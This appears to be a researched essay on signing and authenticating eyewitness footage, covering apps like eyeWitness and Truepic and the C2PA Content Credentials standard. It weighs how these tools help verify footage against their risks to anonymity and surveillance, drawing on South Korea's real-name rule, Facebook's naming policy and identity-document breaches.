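Governments have long dismissed inconvenient footage as fake. Sri Lanka's government denied an incident involving its forces and claimed the video was doctored, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *IBA-backed app helps document war crimes* (2021). As image generators improve, such denials become easier to believe. In September 2025 President Trump told reporters that a video of a bag falling from a White House window was probably AI-generated, although his staff had already indicated it was real.

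Software that looks for signs of AI can add to confusion about whether a video is real. In 2021 Myanmar's military released a video in which the jailed former chief minister of Yangon accused Aung San Suu Kyi of corruption. An online detector rated it 95% likely to be a deepfake, and the result spread quickly on Twitter. Sam Gregory of WITNESS told Coda Story that it was most likely a real recording of a forced confession. A signature from the camera would have been better evidence of where the video came from, though it could not have shown whether the prisoner was speaking freely.

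Courts face the same problem with far more material. Quick (2026) argues in *Toward Cybersecurity Standards for Digital Evidence at the ICC* that the International Criminal Court has modernised how it collects evidence faster than how it authenticates it. Signing footage at capture would help, but a witness who skips this step can't go back and do it when an official calls the video fake a year later.

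Some witnesses have already benefited. After Twitter users accused Muhammad Najem, a 15-year-old in Syria, of lying about his location, he began recording with Truepic, a commercial capture app, and Al Jazeera used one of his videos. He was already campaigning under his own name to 25,000 followers, so the extra data exposed him less than it would have exposed someone in hiding. Users of eyeWitness have also supported compensation claims in Ukraine, according to the International Bar Association's *Technology meets justice*, which marked the app's tenth anniversary in 2025.

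But proving that footage is authentic is often not enough to bring justice. In Nigeria, eyeWitness users documented more than 70 attacks on farming communities in five states. Gallina and colleagues report that, as of 2023, none of these attacks appeared to have led to a prosecution, even where victims had named the attackers.

### People who can't sign, or daren't

WITNESS interviewed toolmakers, lawyers and forensic experts for its 2019 report and set out 14 dilemmas. The first is about who gets left out. Amber, one of the companies in the study, worked mainly with American police forces to build signing into officers' body cameras. A protester filming an arrest had no equivalent, so the officer's footage would come with better proof that it was authentic.

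Older phones cause a similar problem, because Truepic puts a yellow warning on pictures from devices whose security it can't confirm. Most capture tools also flag "rooted" or "jailbroken" phones, whose owners have removed the manufacturer's restrictions, because such phones can run software that fakes the location. But people in China and Myanmar modify their phones to reach apps that the authorities block, so their footage carries a warning too.

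The second dilemma is that signatures can be used for surveillance. WITNESS compares them to the tiny yellow dots that most colour laser printers add to every page, which let police trace a document to one machine. Toolmakers can reduce the risk by collecting less. Truepic decided not to record a unique device fingerprint, because it did little to authenticate a picture and might identify the phone. It also lets users share an exact location, only a city, or nothing. These location settings help only if users choose correctly under stress, and a signing mode gives fewer visible cues than a camera flash. Someone who leaves it on by mistake may reveal where and when a meeting took place, even if others in the picture never agreed to it.

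The fear may also lead some witnesses not to film, or to keep their footage to themselves. A search at a checkpoint may turn up the app itself, so security advice for Arabic-speaking Truepic users included deleting it before crossing.

Witnesses who do upload must rely on whoever keeps the data. The data can be stolen or obtained by court order, and the archive can change owners. Izitru, an early image-checking service, closed after the American military research agency DARPA licensed its technology in 2016, and its users had two months to delete their files. Security flaws can also undermine the evidence. In 2018 the researcher Josh Mitchell tested body cameras from five companies and found that attackers could remotely alter footage on some of them without leaving a trace.

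### When unsigned footage starts to look false

Viewers may take a tick beside a signed video as an endorsement of its caption and begin to doubt every video without a tick. WITNESS calls the second danger a "ratchet effect", in which a new technology raises the standard of proof for people who can't safely meet it. Witnesses who once had to answer specific doubts about their footage would then have to explain why it isn't signed.

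An unsigned video can become much less believable just because other people start signing theirs. Suppose that 90 of every 100 videos reaching a newsroom are genuine, and that fakes never carry a valid signature. If 1% of the genuine videos are signed, an unsigned video is still about 90% likely to be genuine. If 90% of them are signed, the unsigned videos consist of 9 genuine ones and 10 fakes, so the chance falls to 47%.

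That 47% would be badly wrong for some witnesses. If only 1% of people who film abuses in Central Papua sign their videos, an unsigned clip from there deserves about as much trust as before, assuming fakes are no more common there. To make this correction, an editor has to know something about the person who filmed, which an anonymous witness is trying to withhold. A confirmed location may be enough, though, for the editor to judge how common signing is there.

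Signed footage is still so rare that a missing signature should count for almost nothing. Users of eyeWitness sent about 42,000 files from Ukraine in the first 18 months of the full-scale war, while YouTube alone held more than 4 million videos of the war in Syria. But people don't wait until signing is common to doubt unsigned footage. In Johnny Depp's dispute with Amber Heard, his lawyer argued against her photographs partly by saying they contained "no metadata". WITNESS also cites a 2017 Dartmouth study in which a general warning about false news made people less likely to believe true headlines.

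Governments could make signing mandatory. Since 2018, Tanzania has required bloggers with large followings to register and pay about two million shillings, which drove many offline. WITNESS fears that other states could similarly allow only authenticated video, and that platforms might choose to rank unsigned posts lower.

Gregory (2014), in *How An Eyewitness Mode Helps Activists (and Others) Be Trusted*, urged phone makers and platforms to offer everyone an optional proof mode. Most people who happen to film a beating won't have a human rights app, he argued, and having one could mark them out as activists. If millions of people used the same mode for insurance claims and news tips, having it on a phone would reveal almost nothing about the owner. But widespread use would also raise the share of genuine footage that is signed, which would make unsigned footage more suspect and add to the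 pressure on people who don't sign.

Camera makers can now build in signing under a shared standard, C2PA, which makes a large rise in signed footage more likely. Keeping signing optional slows that rise, as long as newsrooms and courts don't penalise people for leaving it off. If phones could prove they were genuine cameras without revealing which phone recorded the footage, more people who fear being identified could sign. People with old or modified phones would still have only unsigned video.

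## Content Credentials and the trail back to the maker

The shared standard for signing footage comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The signed records are called Content Credentials, and C2PA says more than 6,000 of its members and affiliates have live uses for them. People have to choose to install an app like eyeWitness, but Content Credentials come built into cameras, editing programs and image generators, so they also reach people who have never thought about evidence.

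### From the camera to the viewer

When a camera that supports the standard takes a picture, it writes a set of statements called assertions. One may give the camera's make and model, another the time and place, and another a label such as "Digital capture sampled from real life". One assertion contains a hash of the picture, which ties the set to that file.

The camera then lists the hashes of all these assertions in a second record, the claim, and signs the claim with its private key. Altering the picture invalidates its hash, editing an assertion invalidates that assertion's hash in the claim, and rewriting the claim invalidates the signature. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, defines the manifest as the assertions, claim and signature together. The manifest is usually stored inside the file.

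The signature comes with a certificate in the X.509 format, which websites also use. The certificate contains the signer's name and public key, a serial number and an expiry date. C2PA keeps a trust list of the certificate authorities it accepts. Only a hardware or software product can sign a claim, so the certificate normally names a company or device, not the photographer.

Because certificates expire, the camera can also have a timestamp authority sign the current time together with a hash of the camera's signature. Years later, a verifier can still tell that the camera signed while its certificate was valid. C2PA (2025) maintains a separate trust list for these authorities.

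If the photographer crops the picture, the editing program adds a second manifest that describes the change and signs it with the program's own certificate, while the first manifest stays in the file. A user can have the program redact the location assertion, and the new manifest then records the redaction.

Because many platforms strip metadata on upload, C2PA encourages companies to keep a copy of the manifest in an outside repository. Software can find the copy using a watermark in the picture or a fingerprint computed from how it looks, a link C2PA calls a soft binding. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025), a study for the World Privacy Forum, an American research group, found no central repository and few outside ones of any kind. Adobe's tools, however, already store manifests in the company's cloud.

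The viewer's software, called a validator, recomputes the hashes, checks the signature and follows the certificate back to the trust list. It rates a manifest "well-formed" if its structure is correct, "valid" if the hashes and signature also match, and "trusted" if, in addition, the certificate leads to an authority on the list. Even a trusted manifest shows only that a listed product signed these statements about this file. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) stresses that the statements may be false.

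### Why names moved to a separate standard

Early versions of the standard allowed assertions to name people, and also allowed people to sign under a pseudonym or anonymously, which WITNESS (2022) welcomed as protection for human rights defenders. Version 2.0, published in January 2024, removed people and organisations from the core standard. Its drafters called this a "philosophical change". They wanted to separate how a file was made from who made it. Kaye and Dixon add that C2PA aimed to avoid exposing at-risk creators.

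But many users want their names attached. Artists want credit, and some news organisations consider their name the most important part of the record. A month after version 2.0 appeared, a new body, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), held its first meeting, partly so that identity could be handled outside the core specification. It approved its first identity specification that September.

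The CAWG identity assertion is an extra statement inside the manifest, in which someone who holds a credential, such as a newsroom with its own certificate, signs for their role in making the file. A person without a certificate can use a service that checks their online accounts and vouches for them. Adobe's service works with LinkedIn's verification system, which relies on identity-checking companies such as CLEAR and Persona, so a name in a manifest may be traceable to a passport check. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Kaye that CAWG would probably eventually accept government-issued digital identities such as Estonia's as well.

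Moving identity out of the core standard had a drawback for people who wanted to sign without giving a name. Under the earlier versions, a product could sign on behalf of an individual or a small group without being on any trust list. The core standard no longer names the activist, but an activist who wants a trusted signature must now use a listed product or get their own tool listed, which gives them less say over who signs. C2PA acknowledges that this may raise barriers for individuals and small organisations.

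### A name the filmmaker did not mean to attach

In July 2026 WITNESS published *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, which examines how these records could expose people. Jacobo Castellanos was the lead author, and about thirty experts reviewed it. WITNESS (2026) attributes the harm to misuse by regulators, capture of the system's architecture, and failures in how companies build their tools. The group wants provenance to work and, as a member of C2PA, has tried to build human rights protections into the standard (WITNESS, *Human Rights In Standards*, 2025).

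The report sets out seven constructed scenarios, which Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quoted at length in August and described as fictional. They are useful for testing whether existing features could combine to expose someone, but they aren't evidence of how often that happens.

In one scenario, a documentary filmmaker uses production software that supports C2PA because her international distributors require it. When she installs it, she enters her name, email address and country. By default, the software uses the CAWG identity extension to put her account details into every file she exports. She could turn this off, but the option is in an advanced panel she has never opened, and it is worded for people who know the specifications.

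For most of the year this does her no harm. Then she happens to film a confrontation between managers and workers who are organising without official recognition. She tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom organisation abroad, but she exports it without checking the credentials panel, so the file includes her name.

Every signature in the file is valid, the identity assertion works as CAWG intended, and nobody has attacked the system. The organisation abroad now knows who she is, which she didn't want, and so does anyone who later gets an unaltered copy. If the organisation posts the clip on a platform that strips manifests, the public copy may lose her name. But if her software also put a watermark in the video and stored the manifest in a repository, anyone who looks up the watermark may be able to recover it.

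An alert editor could delete the manifest before publishing. C2PA acknowledges that its standard doesn't protect against complete removal. This weakens it as a defence against forgers, who can strip a label that marks a picture as AI-generated, but removal is also the filmmaker's best way to avoid being traced. C2PA encourages soft bindings so that records survive stripping, and these would take away that protection.

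Governments, as well as software makers, could decide that her name goes in. WITNESS warns that a government could make journalists register with a national authority before their files carry verified credentials. The specification already permits compulsory identity assertions, so the government wouldn't need to change it. WITNESS thinks a more likely danger in the near term is a well-meaning regulator who requires Content Credentials without understanding the requirement's other effects. Laws that require marks on AI output, which a later section covers, make that mistake easier.

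### Certificates that link one picture to the next

If a camera has its own certificate, that certificate acts as a pseudonym, so the camera's files are not anonymous even when they leave out the photographer's name. A photographer who sells a signed wedding picture under her own name also links her name to any protest pictures signed by the same camera.

A manufacturer could avoid this by giving thousands of cameras the same certificate, but then it couldn't shut out one cheat without shutting out everyone who shares it. Adam Horshack showed that he could get a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. If 10,000 honest photographers had shared that certificate, they would all have lost it too. Separate certificates limit a revocation to one camera, but they also make each owner's pictures linkable.

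Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, describes a photographer in danger who documents abuses and might instead want viewers to know only that she works for a particular news agency. The agency would rather not be able to tell which of its photographers took the picture, so that nobody can force it to say. A CAWG credential could disclose only her employer, but Paquin points out that C2PA also requires an X.509 signature from the product on every file, and that signature can link her pictures even if the credential doesn't. Designs that use a fresh certificate for each picture, or hide which member of a group signed, belong with the anonymous credentials discussed later.

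### A documentation group and its unusual tool

When all users of a product share one certificate, the file still contains the product's name. In another of WITNESS's scenarios, an organisation documents war crimes in a conflict zone and leaves its name out of the credentials to protect its field staff. In safer countries it uses the same tool but signs its footage with its own name, because tribunals and monitoring bodies give more weight to material from a source they know.

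The organisation submits the conflict footage to a monitoring body, and the footage enters a partly public record. Services that index manifests from many platforms have made tool signatures searchable. Someone working for the state looks up the signature on the footage and finds it on dozens of files that the organisation has published under its own name. Because the organisation is also known to have people in the area, the matching signature is enough to connect it to the footage.

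The state has not broken into anything or spied on anyone. WITNESS says the anonymity set was the people who used that tool in that region at that time, and that it was small enough to matter. Suppose ten groups document abuses in the region and the state suspects them all equally. If only two of them use the tool, the signature reduces the suspects from ten to two, but if all ten use the same popular phone camera, it doesn't narrow the list.

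This scenario is harder to prevent than the filmmaker's. Better default settings would have kept her name out of the file, but the documentation group had already taken that precaution. Its mistake was to sign openly somewhere else, perhaps years earlier, for good reasons. The group could use a different tool for dangerous work, but that only helps if many other people in the region use it too.

The weak point in the story is the index, because Kaye and Dixon found few repositories in 2025. A state might therefore not be able to look up a tool signature as easily as WITNESS imagines. It could still download the ten groups' public archives and read the manifests itself, which would take more work but no special access.

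### Patterns across many files

Someone who can link a photographer's files can also combine the information in them. WITNESS describes a state that copies a manifest repository and maps an activist's movements from months of recorded times and places. This is an example of the mosaic effect, which the Berkeley Protocol includes a warning about.

A phone company's location records would make this worse. Suppose 5,000 phones were near a protest where a camera signed a picture. The same camera signed another picture at a protest in a second city, where 50 of those phones were also present. It signed a third picture in a village where only one of the 50 had been. The investigators now have a phone number. They could not have found it without knowing that one camera took all three pictures, so unlinkable signatures would have protected the photographer even if the pictures still included their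 times and places.

Viewers normally see only a short label, such as a note that someone edited the picture with AI. Kaye and Dixon point out that every company or program in the chain can read all the unredacted data behind the label. This can include latitude, longitude, altitude and a depth map, which gives the distance from the camera to each point in the scene. Investigators in earlier sections had to work out where a camera stood from minarets and windows, and a depth map would give them much of the information they had to measure.

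Redaction offers limited protection. The standard lets users remove only some kinds of assertion. Removing the location from a file also doesn't change a manifest that someone has already stored elsewhere, and C2PA warns that a soft-binding lookup may recover the earlier version with the sensitive data in it. A witness would need to redact the file before first uploading it, or be able to delete the stored copy too.

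### Records of signing and checking

Signing can leave traces outside the file. A device that requests a timestamp, checks a certificate or sends a manifest to a repository contacts a server, which may log the device's internet address and the time. The timestamp authority receives only a hash of the signature, not the picture, but the published file includes the signature. Police who obtain the authority's logs can hash the signature, find the matching entry and see which address sent the request. A photographer can avoid this by signing offline and either going without a timestamp or adding one later over a connection that doesn't lead back to them.

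Viewers can also leave traces when they check a file, because their validator may fetch a manifest from a repository or ask the certificate's issuer whether it has revoked the certificate. Either request can show who checked which file, when, and roughly from where. WITNESS says that the C2PA specifications provide no way to ask viewers for consent and don't require anyone to tell them about this. A reader who checks whether a banned video is genuine may therefore leave a record linking their IP address to the video.

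When a reader checks with the issuer whether a certificate has been revoked, the issuer learns which camera took the picture if each camera has its own certificate. If thousands of cameras share one, the issuer learns only that someone checked a picture from that model.

An older method reveals less. The issuer publishes a list of every certificate it has revoked, and the validator downloads the whole list and searches it on the viewer's device. According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), C2PA forbids such lists and permits only direct queries to the issuer, which it makes optional out of concern for privacy. The paper argues that both decisions are wrong, because a validator that skips the check may accept a stolen key, and the lists would have protected viewers' privacy better.

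### How much assurance the exposure buys

Golaszewski and colleagues, who include researchers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County and the US National Security Agency (NSA), tested how well the system protects against forgery. They examined the specifications, several validators and C2PA's programme for certifying products. They also made a formal model, a mathematical description of the protocols that lets software search systematically for ways an attacker could interfere.

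C2PA makes two security claims: validators should detect tampering with the credentials and changes to the signed parts of the file. The researchers added three goals they consider essential: the camera and the validator should agree on the time of signing, different validators should agree with each other, and a change to any part of the file should be detectable. They found that the specifications and products meet none of the five goals.

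The formal analysis found that a timestamp covers the camera's signature, but nothing the camera signs refers back to the timestamp. An attacker can therefore replace the timestamp, and the signature stays valid. The researchers did this to a real image, and validators displayed the new date without warning that it might not be the original. If the maker of the Papuan torture video had signed it in February, someone who wanted to discredit it could have circulated a copy that appeared to date from after the general's denial. The researchers propose putting a timestamped statement inside the material that the camera signs.

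Some validators skip the revocation check, as the Nikon case shows. Months after Nikon revoked the certificate, Adobe's inspection tool still reported Horshack's AI image as validly signed. Another validator reported it as invalid, but neither result showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate. Genuine files can also fail validation. An unaltered image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 but failed a year later.

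The location data matters most to a witness. C2PA allows some data to sit in an "exclusion range", which the signature does not protect, so that users can remove their location later. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone stores the GPS position there. The researchers changed the position in a Pixel photograph, and a conforming validator showed the false location without flagging the change. A witness who leaves the location in therefore reveals to the police where they stood, but a defence lawyer can truthfully tell the court that anyone could have altered it. The researchers think C2PA could make redaction safer with additional signatures.

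The researchers regard the underlying cryptography as sound. To sign an entirely fake picture, an attacker still needs a stolen key or a way to trick a genuine device, as Horshack had. Their verdict that C2PA fails every goal depends partly on the revocation gap, which mainly helps attackers who already have one or the other. The timestamp and location problems are more troubling for human rights work because an attacker needs only a copy of the file to exploit them.

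The Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, published in January 2026, incorporate some of the researchers' suggestions, but version 2.4, published in April, addressed none of their remaining concerns. The researchers call C2PA promising but say people should not yet rely on it for journalism or legal evidence. Those are the uses for which a witness would most plausibly accept the risk of signing.

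### What C2PA and its supporters reply

C2PA's own study of how the system could hurt people is franker than its critics might expect. Its ratings of several harms (C2PA, 2024) include the following.

| Possible harm | Severity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer ways to stay anonymous or pseudonymous | High | High |
| Viewers tracked when software fetches data for a file | Moderate | High |
| Searches for everything recorded in one area | High | Moderate |
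| Dissidents tracked through manifest repositories | High | Low to moderate |
| Genuine media discredited for lacking credentials | High | High |

These are the judgments of a task force that consulted experts and affected communities, not measurements. But they show that C2PA considers the loss of anonymity a likely result of using its standard, and more likely than the repository tracking that WITNESS describes.

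C2PA (2024) responds in its list of remedies that using the standard is optional and that no C2PA process requires sensitive information. Since version 2.0, it has barred explicit personal details from the assertions it defines itself. It advises companies to let people opt in, show them what a manifest will contain before signing, and let them control whether a repository stores the manifest or makes it searchable. The proposed remedies also include lobbying by C2PA against laws that would misuse the system.

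If her software's maker had followed this advice, the filmmaker would have seen her name in a preview and could have removed it. But most of the advice is only guidance, and Kaye and Dixon warn that products could override C2PA's privacy protections. The ban on personal details also covers only C2PA's own assertions, and companies can add CAWG's or create their own. Credentials are optional, but the filmmaker's distributor insisted on them, so she could have refused to use the software only by giving up her international distribution.

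C2PA also tells viewers not to dismiss a file because it has no credentials, since some people have good reasons not to use them. Kaye and Dixon found that the design works against this advice. If a photographer uses an older camera, or someone removes the manifest, the system treats the gap as a break in the chain and a sign of possibly untrusted changes. It treats a person who removes the manifest to protect themselves the same way as a forger who removes it to hide something.

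Supporters argue that weak assurance should be strengthened. The NSA and cybersecurity agencies in Australia, Canada and Britain backed Content Credentials in guidance that the US Department of Defense published in January 2025, though they described the standard as still evolving. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a study from Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) say that the certification programme now sets and enforces security levels for signing certificates. Golaszewski and colleagues object that certification relies largely on companies' self-reporting, and that the programme sets no security requirements for validators. Both may be right, because Young, Vaughan and colleagues are describing the products that sign files, while Golaszewski and colleagues are mainly describing the products that check them.

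Young and colleagues also say that an ordinary offline camera can't provide high-confidence provenance, because its owner can tamper with it. They recommend building a secure enclave, a protected area of the chip, into cameras and phones, and suggest that validators show less confidence in signatures from less secure devices. Like Truepic's warnings on older phones, the lower confidence would count against witnesses without a new device, including those who keep an old phone offline for fear of leaving a record on a server.

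## How identity records lead to harm

Content Credentials are too new to show what happens when people's names stay tied to what they publish for years, but South Korea has longer experience with this. From July 2007 to August 2012, it required its largest websites to check users' identities before letting them post. The names did not have to appear on the page, but they had to be kept on file.

### South Korea's real-name rule

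Around 2005, anonymous posters exposed the identities of several South Koreans and abused them online. One was a young woman who had refused to clean up after her dog on the subway. Within days, strangers had found out her name and past and were asking about her relatives, according to *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (Cho and Kim, 2012). A series of celebrity suicides, allegedly prompted by malicious comments, added to the pressure for a law requiring real names online, according to *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online* (Lee, 2012).

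In its review, the Constitutional Court of Korea (2012) said the rule was meant to deter people from posting threats or libel by making them identifiable. If they posted anyway, the victim would have a name to use in a lawsuit or police report.

Sites could check identity in several ways, but most paid a credit agency to match the user's name with their resident registration number, which the state issues to citizens. Users could then post under a nickname. The site had to keep the identity record until six months after the post came down, so if nobody deleted the post, the record could last indefinitely. A site that defied an order to comply could be fined up to 30 million won.

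The rule covered 35 websites in 2007. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 daily users, and the number rose to 153. Readers still saw only a pseudonym, but the site, the credit agency and the state could all find out whose it was.

### What happened to abusive comments

The regulator, the Korea Communications Commission, found that malicious comments fell from 13.9% of forum messages in 2007 to 13.0% in 2008, according to Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012).

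Cho and Kim found a larger effect on one of two political forums. They measured the share of posts containing any of 34 swear words. On the forum that used nicknames, the share fell from 5.16% in the 60 days before the rule to 3.71% in the 60 days after. Over the same period a year earlier, it had risen from 5.95% to 6.68%. On a newspaper's forum that had always displayed real names, it stayed at about 4.7%.

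The cause of the fall is unclear. Most large sites already checked identity at sign-up, so existing members had nothing new to do. Publicity about the rule, or fear of prosecution for libel, may have mattered more than the extra records. Cho and Kim's results also conflict on who changed. Their totals show the clearest improvement among frequent posters, but when they followed individual users, people who had posted only once swore less and the heaviest posters swore more.

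*An empirical analysis of the effect of the real-name system* (Woo, Nah and Choi, 2010) compared posts on a popular community site before and after the real-name rule. Abuse fell in replies but not in original posts. The drop came from people who would otherwise have answered an insult with an insult.

A later study, *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming* (Cho and Kwon, 2015), found that identity checks increased abusive language. It compared comments on 26 news sites during the general election campaign. By April 2012 the government had announced that it would drop the requirement, and some of the sites had stopped checking identities while others continued. People who chose to comment through a social media account, where their friends could see them, were less abusive. However, the sites chose whether to keep checking, and people who volunteer to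 be seen may be politer to begin with.

These studies suggest that the rule reduced some kinds of abuse by a point or two in its first months. None found the change in behaviour that the rule's supporters had hoped for.

### The theft

In July 2011 hackers broke into SK Communications, which ran the web portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. They took names, email addresses, phone numbers, resident registration numbers and passwords. The company had encoded the registration numbers and passwords. The Korea Times reported that the two sites had 35 million users between them, in a country of about 50 million people, and that the company did not yet know how many users the theft had affected.

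Under the rule, sites could not legally delete the records of people who posted. The rule did not cause the break-in, and many sites had collected registration numbers before 2007, but the legal blog Inside Privacy judged that it made the breach worse. Within weeks, the government confirmed that it planned to abolish the rule.

Users could change a stolen password, but courts at first refused to let them change their stolen registration numbers. The theft also undermined the identity check, because anyone with another person's name and number could pass as that person. Open Net's *Internet identity verification rule struck down in 2012* (2023), by an expert witness in the constitutional case, says that the breaches of 2011 and 2012 together exposed more identity records than South Korea has people.

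### Handing names to the police

South Korea's Telecommunications Business Act let investigators ask a phone or internet company for a user's name, address and registration number without a warrant. The companies granted more than 99.5% of these requests, according to *Concerns and Recommendations on the Republic of Korea* (2015), a submission to the United Nations by the campaign group People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy. Investigators obtained the details of more than 6 million people this way in 2011, and of nearly 10 million in 2013.

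Phone companies made about 90% of these disclosures. If that share held in 2011, websites disclosed records on roughly 600,000 people. The real-name rule was therefore a small part of the system, but it covered the records that linked people's names to their opinions.

Between March 2008 and January 2009, a man using the name Minerva wrote nearly 300 posts on a forum run by the South Korean portal Daum. He criticised economic policy and predicted the collapse of Lehman Brothers and the fall of the won. The authorities identified him as Park Dae-sung, arrested him and put him on trial for upsetting the financial markets. The court acquitted him in April 2009, as Caragliano recounts in *Real Names and Responsible Speech*, but by then he had lost his anonymity.

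In 2012 an appeal court ordered a portal to pay about 500 dollars to a user whose details it had given to police investigating a video clip about the culture minister. Within two weeks all the major portals had stopped answering requests made without a warrant. PSPD says that the police then got the same data with warrants, without delay. The Korea Herald reported that the number of warrants served on Naver, the largest portal, rose sharply over the following months.

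A judge must approve a search warrant, but the warrant does not always limit how much information a company hands over. In the first half of 2024, Kakao, which runs South Korea's main messaging app, answered 15,893 search warrant requests and gave information on about 5.7 million "cases", according to Asia Economy. That is an average of about 360 per request.

Phone companies refused to say whether they had disclosed customers' details, so customers often never found out and could not sue. In July 2022 the Constitutional Court ruled that the law was defective because it did not require anyone to notify the customers. Open Net (2022), a group that campaigns for internet freedom, welcomed that part of the ruling but regretted that the court still did not require a warrant.

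### People who said less

Self-censorship is difficult to measure because researchers can't count comments that people decided not to write. Woo, Nah and Choi came close to measuring it. After the rule took effect, the site they studied had fewer posts, replies and participants, and users deleted more of what they had already written. Someone who deletes an old post has probably reconsidered the risk of leaving it up.

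Cho and Kim also found that average daily posts on the nickname forum fell from 462 to 388 in the first three weeks. Over six months, however, posting rose well above its earlier level, and they concluded that political news affected posting more than the rule did.

That conclusion may be right about the total number of posts, but the total may not reflect the harm. If a civil servant stops writing about corruption in her ministry and a newcomer starts arguing about the election, the total stays the same. Neither study could show whether the people who left had more to fear than those who replaced them.

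### Why the court struck the rule down

In 2010, the online news company Media Today and three users who had tried to post anonymously challenged the rule. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck it down on 23 August 2012.

The judges accepted that preventing abuse was a legitimate aim and that identity checks were a suitable way to attempt it. They also rejected the claim that the rule amounted to censorship before publication, since it did not depend on a post's content.

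They objected that the state had less intrusive ways to do the same thing. Police could trace an offender through an internet address, sites could remove or temporarily block a post, and victims could sue. Someone determined to hide could avoid being traced by using another person's computer, but they could also get around the rule by using another person's name and registration number.

The court then weighed the rule's benefits against its harms. The regulator's own research had found no significant fall in defamatory posts, and users could move to foreign sites. YouTube had responded to the rule in 2009 by switching off uploads and comments for accounts set to South Korea, and users got around the block by changing their country setting. The judges wrote that the rule treated citizens "as if they are all potential wrongdoers". It deterred lawful speech by people unsure what was illegal,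 exposed users' data to leaks and misuse, and shut out anyone without a registration number.

Identity checks continued in South Korea after the ruling. A separate rule requiring them on news sites during election campaigns stood until the Constitutional Court struck it down in January 2021. Choi reports in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System* that in December 2022 the court voted five to four to uphold checks on message boards run by public institutions. The big commercial sites also kept checking users, though the law no longer required it. ETNews reported that Naver, Kakao and Google still verified new members through their phones, which left people who wanted to join the national conversation little choice but to identify themselves.

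### Facebook's version

Facebook made people use their real names, though no law required it to, and it showed those names to everyone. It did not check most accounts in advance, but if its software or another user flagged a name as false, the account holder had to prove the name was genuine.

Facebook's real-name policy let hostile users and governments silence people by reporting them. In 2010 the page "We are all Khaled Said", named after an Egyptian killed by police, was asking its more than 400,000 followers to document fraud in the parliamentary elections. Facebook removed it on election day after discovering that its administrator used a pseudonym. Caragliano reports that Facebook restored the page only when someone in the United States, where it was safer to be named, agreed to stand in as administrator. This let the Egyptian administrator stay anonymous.

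In September 2014 Facebook suspended the accounts of several hundred drag performers and other people, many of them in San Francisco, who used names that did not match their documents. Chris Cox, then its head of product, apologised and explained that one person had reported them all. Facebook also locked out Native American users, including Dana Lone Hill, because it mistook their legal names for invented ones. In late 2015 the company began asking people who reported a name for more context and letting account holders explain special circumstances.

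South Korea's rule would have suited the drag performers better, since they could have kept their stage names in public. Facebook's rule suited people who had no official number. Neither rule was safe for the Egyptian administrator, who was in danger from the government.

### Documents sent to prove an age

More than half of US states have passed laws requiring online platforms to check users' ages, the EFF reported in December 2025. Platforms often do this by asking for a photograph of an identity document or estimating age from the user's face.

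In September 2025 attackers broke into the customer support system used by the chat service Discord. The breach exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' government identity documents. Discord's contractors had been using the photographs to review appeals from people the service had judged too young. The attackers claimed to have more than 2.1 million such photographs, but Discord rejected that figure as part of an attempt to extort money.

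The cause of the theft remains disputed. Discord's *Notice of Data Incident* (2025) attributed it to a contractor's compromised device, and Discord identified the contractor as 5CA, a customer support firm. 5CA denied that anyone had broken into its systems and suggested human error elsewhere, according to BeyondMachines' *Discord reports breach at third-party customer service provider exposing user information* (2025). Several months later, Fortune (2026) mentioned the theft again when Persona, another of Discord's identity contractors, came under scrutiny.

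The people whose documents were exposed had been wrongly flagged or had needed a human to review their case. Those who passed the age check without trouble did not need to send a document to support. Even when a system protects its main process well, its most sensitive records can end up with whoever handles the exceptions.

In-person identity checks carry the same risk. Licensed clubs in New South Wales, Australia, are legally required to verify who comes in, and many use an outside company to do it. A breach at one such company, Outabox, may have affected a million people, according to the Disruptive Competition Project's *Shielded Speech*. Police arrested a man in Sydney and investigated the case as blackmail or corporate sabotage.

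### Insiders and new uses

An employee with a login can misuse identity records without breaking in. In August 2022 a US jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. He had looked up the email addresses and phone numbers behind accounts that criticised the royal family. Twitter had never asked those critics for passports, but the contact details they gave to open an account were enough to put them at risk, just as a leaked source file endangers someone who has filmed the police.

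Records can also become dangerous when an institution lawfully uses them for a new purpose. South Korean sites first collected registration numbers to manage their own memberships. People who signed up to a portal in 2003 had not agreed to any other use, but the real-name rule then turned their records into evidence, and the telecommunications law let investigators request them for any investigation.

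In the United States, identity records may expose people to investigation for their political views. In September 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum on domestic terrorism that lists "anti-capitalism" and "extremism on migration, race and gender" among the signs of a violent movement. Adams and Gabriele (2026), in *Anonymity is Important for Democracy — and It's Also at Risk*, argue that age checks and digital identity systems are spreading just as the government takes more interest in who holds such views. They give no example of investigators using age-check records to identify these people. But the records would already exist if an investigator wanted them, and the person might never learn of the request.

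### People without the right documents

The World Bank estimated in 2022 that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity. More than half were children, and most lived in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia. A website that requires an identity document shuts out the adults among them.

The figure leaves out people whose documents the system will not accept. Foreigners living in South Korea had passports, and Koreans who had settled abroad often had citizenship papers from another country. Neither group had a resident registration number, so they could not post on the sites covered by the rule. The Constitutional Court said this denied them free expression on those sites altogether.

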